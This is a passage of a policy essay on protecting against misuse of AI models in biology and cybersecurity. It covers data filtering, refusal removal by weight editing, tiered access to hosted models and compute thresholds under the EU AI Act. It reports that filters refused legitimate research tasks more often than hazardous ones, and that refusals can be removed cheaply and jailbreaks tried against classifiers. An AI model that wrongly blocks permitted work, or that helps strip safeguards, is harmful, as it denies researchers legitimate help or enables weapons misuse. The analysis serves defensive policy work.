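These experiments suggest one reason biology might be easier to protect than cybersecurity. Part of the danger in biology comes from specialised facts that most users never need, so a developer can leave them out. But writing exploits depends heavily on general programming and an understanding of how software fails. Defenders need that understanding too, and a developer can't remove programming without ruining the product.

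*Deep Ignorance* supports the first half of this argument. The Perl experiments offer some support for the second, since removing one programming skill often damaged another. Broad edits also stopped cleanly more often for film facts than for Perl, but the two tests used different settings and stopping rules. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities as closely connected as offensive hacking and defensive security.

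TAR is a partial counterexample. It suppressed answers to cybersecurity questions about as well as answers to biology questions, with a smaller loss of general knowledge. But those were multiple-choice questions about facts, so the result shows only that cybersecurity also includes facts that a developer can suppress. A model's score on such a test doesn't establish whether it can write a working exploit.

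GLM-5.3 got better at writing exploits after Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws, so this skill doesn't come from general programming ability alone. Developers could omit that training from open-weight models, but the models would keep whatever exploit-writing ability comes from general programming, and they would be less useful to defenders.

Besides factual knowledge, making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill, troubleshooting and judgement, which multiple-choice questions barely measure. A strong general model could reason about some of the problems involved using harmless biology and information supplied in the prompt. The gpt-oss result suggests that reducing the amount of biology text doesn't guarantee a noticeable gap in ability.

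The evidence therefore points more to a difference between specialised facts and general skills than to one between biology and cybersecurity. Each field involves both facts and skills, though probably in different proportions. None of these studies tested this directly. A direct test would train one model without text about biological threats and another without text about exploits, then give both models realistic tasks and try to restore what was missing.

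### Missing knowledge is not a surviving refusal

Even if biology is easier to filter, it doesn't follow that refusals about biology are harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues did not train the basic filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* to follow instructions or refuse requests, so the models' resistance to attack came entirely from what they had not learned.

As an invented example, suppose an edit reduces a model's refusal rate to 5% for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. The developer filtered the biology data, so the model's capability is 5 out of 100 in biology and 60 in cybersecurity. Its usable dangerous capability is then

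biology: 0.95 × 5 = 4.75

cyberattacks: 0.95 × 60 = 57.

The edit removed refusals about cyberattacks and biological weapons equally well, but the attacker gained far more help with cyberattacks. Someone who looked only at the quality of the answers might wrongly conclude that the biological weapons refusals had survived.

To avoid that mistake, a tester can suppress every refusal first and then measure what the model can do, as Dombrowski and colleagues did.

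## Protections that do not depend on the weights

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add protections outside the model that users cannot edit. It can also loosen the protections in one harm category for trusted users and keep the others in place. A developer that publishes the weights gives up both options. Defence then depends on what the developer decided before release and on making the model's help less useful to attackers.

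### Separate switches on hosted models

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use and runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic gave selected cyber defenders Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It planned to give biologists the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber ones still in place.

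The Cracken researchers wanted a similar result from Kimi K2, but their edit also weakened refusals in other categories. To get that result, Anthropic only has to change which safeguards apply to an account. It has also adjusted its biology and cyber safeguards separately. In August it narrowed the biology classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September it loosened the cyber safeguards so that the next version could look for software flaws but not write exploits for them (Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*).

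Security professionals can now apply to use Mythos models through a scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Its three tiers range from everyday defence, such as analysing malware, to authorised attacks on power grids and payment systems. Anthropic states that the scheme changes only the cyber safeguards and that its protections for research biology apply in every tier. Anthropic's descriptions give no biology refusal rates for the models offered through the scheme, although a tester could easily put the same questions to Fable and Mythos.

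*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a different arrangement at OpenAI. Approved defenders with Daybreak Blue access use the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters that normally surround it. Removing the filters makes little difference to the most sensitive requests, because the model itself refuses them. On OpenAI's own test of advanced attack techniques, Sol completed 1.5% of requests with the filters and 2.0% without them. OpenAI therefore trained another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and offers it through Daybreak Red. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of requests on the same test.

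This training changed the weights, so it could have caused the kind of spillover that Mushtaq and colleagues found when they trained away cybersecurity refusals. OpenAI didn't mention biology safeguards in its announcement. This matters because OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as highly capable in biology as well as cybersecurity. The company has a separate access programme for life scientists. OpenAI says the models in that programme answer dual-use questions in more detail but still don't help with weaponisation.

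| Access | Cyber safeguards | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, general use | Block exploit writing | Block professional research |
| Mythos, vetted security users | Looser, depending on tier | Unchanged |
| Mythos, vetted life scientists | Unchanged | Looser |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Outside filters removed | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Model also trained to refuse less | Not stated |
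| OpenAI's life science programme | Not stated | Looser, but weaponisation still blocked |

A biology filter outside the model would limit the harm from any spillover. If the filter misses a fraction m of harmful biology requests, and the model refuses a fraction R of those that get past it, the share that receive an answer is

m × (1 − R).

Suppose the filter misses 10% of harmful requests (m = 0.1) and the model refuses 95% of those that reach it (R = 0.95), so that 0.5% succeed. If cyber training then lowers R to 0.4, the hosted model answers 6% of the requests. A downloaded copy has no filter, so m is 1 and the same model answers 60%. These figures are invented, and they assume that the filter and the model fail independently, but a well-disguised request may get past both.

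### How well hosted safeguards work

The evidence for Fable 5's cyber safeguards is encouraging, though it comes mostly from Anthropic. One of the company's outside partners sent the model single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. Outside hackers competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many tasks. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent all universal jailbreaks. The company aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. It can then update the classifier for every user at once.

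Biology filters seem less accurate. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones.

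Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters, which appeared to react to words such as "pathogen" and to miss hazards that could be found only by analysing an attached data file. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Many of the researchers work for two biotechnology companies that would benefit from models that refuse less, and the tests did not include Fable 5. Even so, a company can turn its biology safeguards on or off separately from its other safeguards and still have them block the wrong requests.

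Access programmes also depend on whom the company lets in. Anthropic checks identities, caps its two offensive tiers at 75 and 25 users per organisation, and normally keeps customers' data to look for misuse. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys. These checks keep out casual misusers, but a dishonest employee of an approved firm could still pass them.

Developers can reduce that risk by giving customers results instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a security product in which Mythos scans a customer's code in the background. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

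A company that hosts a model can also act on what it observes. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 after noticing activity that resembled bioweapons research. Anthropic doesn't know whether the users meant harm.

### Deciding what to publish

Before publishing a model, a developer can remove its refusals and test what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The test doesn't block attacks, but its result is a better basis for deciding whether to publish than the model's refusal rate.

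Such a test can still underestimate the risk. Attackers can keep working on a published model for years, with better tools and new training data, while the developer has to decide after a few weeks or months of testing. A result close to the developer's limit for acceptable risk is a reason to wait.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during the delay. Z.ai also said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. A delay lets software developers fix such flaws before attackers get the model, but two weeks is little time to fix that many, and users then have to install the fixes. The work on GLM-5.3's refusals gave even less protection, because other people put modified versions online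 within days of its release.

A short delay helps even less against biological threats. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the repair to millions of machines, but nobody can immunize a population against a new pathogen that quickly.

Withholding the weights prevents users from editing the model. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November the company released a security version, GPT-6 Cyber, initially to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber its top cyber rating, Critical, and reports that the model built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026)).

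A hosted model can also be withdrawn after release, which no government can do once a model's weights are published. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launch, and Fortune (2026) reported in late June that the US government was still restricting Fable 5 despite its safeguards. Anthropic later restored access.

But one company's decision to withhold weights doesn't bind its competitors. With open-weight models only months behind on cyberattacks, withholding mostly buys time.

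### The case for openness

Defenders who rely on hosted models can use only what the host allows. At first, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Individual researchers can apply only for the most restricted tier of Anthropic's cyber programme, and security firms need separate approval to work for clients. Many defenders have also met high refusal rates from the leading hosted models. This can matter in an emergency, as it did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

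The suspension of Fable 5 is evidence that a government and a company can stop a dangerous model quickly, but it also means that a hospital or a security team can lose a tool overnight for reasons unrelated to anything it did. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after such a suspension.

Independent research is perhaps the strongest argument for releasing weights. Arditi and colleagues could find the refusal direction because they could examine and alter models' internal activity, and the Cracken researchers could edit 24 models because the models' developers had published the weights. O'Brien and colleagues built their own models to test data filtering, but few groups can afford to do that. Without open weights, outsiders would have to rely on companies' claims for much of what this research has established, including how fragile refusals are.

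These arguments don't apply equally to every model or subject. Researchers can study how refusal works in models that would be little help to an attacker. A security team may need open weights for exploit development, but that doesn't justify publishing a model with detailed knowledge of pathogens. A developer could publish a model that is strong in security and leave biological threat data out of its training, though the evidence that leaving out the data works comes from much smaller models.

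### Limiting access after release

Hosting platforms that remove modified models or restrict downloads mainly hinder casual users. Rules based on an uploader's description are also easy to evade, as the dispute over edited versions of GLM-5.3 showed.

A platform could test the models instead, since it already has the files. It carries thousands of modified models, but if a few account for most downloads, it could start with those and report their refusal rates by harm category. A security team could then choose a model that still refuses requests about biological weapons. There might be few such models at first, because most modified models known to be in circulation have lost refusals across harm categories.

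Companies that rent out computing power could also limit misuse. Few people own the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.3, so many have to rent chips or use a copy hosted by a cloud company. A company that hosts the model can put filters around it, as Anthropic does with Fable. A company that only rents out chips sees less of how they are used, but it can check who its customers are. Neither approach covers small models that can run on a laptop, or hosts that are unwilling to cooperate, which probably include the illegal resellers the NCSC described.

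### Fixing software faster

Patching, which means repairing software flaws and installing the repairs, works whether the attacker removed a model's refusals, wrote a jailbreak or found the flaw without AI. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC had seen by late November, which supports relying on ordinary security.

AI also helps find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. According to OpenAI, Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine, and OpenAI reported them to Google.

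Repairing the flaws that AI finds is harder than finding them. By August, OpenAI had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to identify more than 400 flaws in one operating system's core that could give an intruder greater control, and it was still working with the developers to fix them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software and may not have time to check hundreds of reports. Anthropic is offering $35 million in credits for securing such projects, and Z.ai offers to scan open-source code with its own models, but neither company can make people install the repairs.

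Publishing a patch can temporarily help attackers. Anthropic notes that they can sometimes work out an exploit from the patch, because it reveals what was wrong with the old version. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then at greater risk than before. Faster AI models shorten the time attackers need to work out an exploit, so organisations have to install updates sooner to get the same protection.

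### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis screening is the closest thing in biology to a protection that works regardless of the model. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who is ordering it. Wintermute and colleagues list screening as one of several layers of protection, along with oversight by research institutions and the practical difficulty of making a weapon.

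Screening of DNA synthesis orders checks the sequence itself, so it may catch a hazard that a filter applied only to the wording of a request would miss. It also applies after a modified model has given someone instructions, because that person still has to obtain physical material.

Screening DNA orders has gaps. Not every company does it, and it doesn't stop someone who can get a dangerous organism from another source or who wants to make chemical weapons. AI can also design proteins that differ from the known dangerous ones. Researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software missed many such redesigned toxins. After an update, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work, but people still have to keep looking for what it misses.

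No one knows how many attacks screening has prevented, because someone who expects screening to block an order may never place it. Biological misuse is hard to count for the same reason.

### Legal duties of people who modify models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

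The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Cheap removal of safeguards falls far below this. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second without pausing, roughly the peak speed of the Nvidia H100, the total would be

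2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹.

The threshold is about 420 times higher. At $2 per GPU-hour, reaching it would cost at least $1.9 million, while Anthropic's edit cost $4,400. Weight editing may not count as training, in which case the relevant compute would be close to zero.

Restoring missing knowledge can also fall below the one-third threshold. The longest attempt by O'Brien and colleagues to teach a filtered model about biological threats used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training.

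A compute threshold is a reasonable way to identify companies that retrain a model so heavily that it is largely their own, but it works poorly for modifications that use little compute and greatly change the risk. Because the Commission's test is only indicative, regulators might argue that removing a powerful model's refusals changes its systemic risk enough to make the modifier a provider. But someone who relied on the published threshold would have good reason to think a provider's duties didn't apply.

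A rule could instead depend on how the modification affects the safeguards. That would cover abliteration, but it could also cover a firm that accidentally weakens a model's refusals. The rule could avoid this by applying only to people who knowingly publish a model with its safeguards removed. It would still be difficult to enforce when the uploader is anonymous or lives abroad, and it wouldn't apply to a model such as GLM-5.2, which helped with exploit development as its developer released it.

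The original developer is easier to find than the people who modify its model. The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to those with systemic risk, so a company that offers such a model in the EU has to assess its dangers whether or not it publishes the weights. Since removing refusals is cheap and common, a company doing a serious assessment would have to assume that somebody will remove them.

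US policy on open weights is less settled. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they approached the abilities of closed ones. A US rule could restrict what American developers publish, and perhaps what American platforms host, but it would have much less effect on Z.ai and Moonshot, which are based in China and could publish their weights elsewhere.
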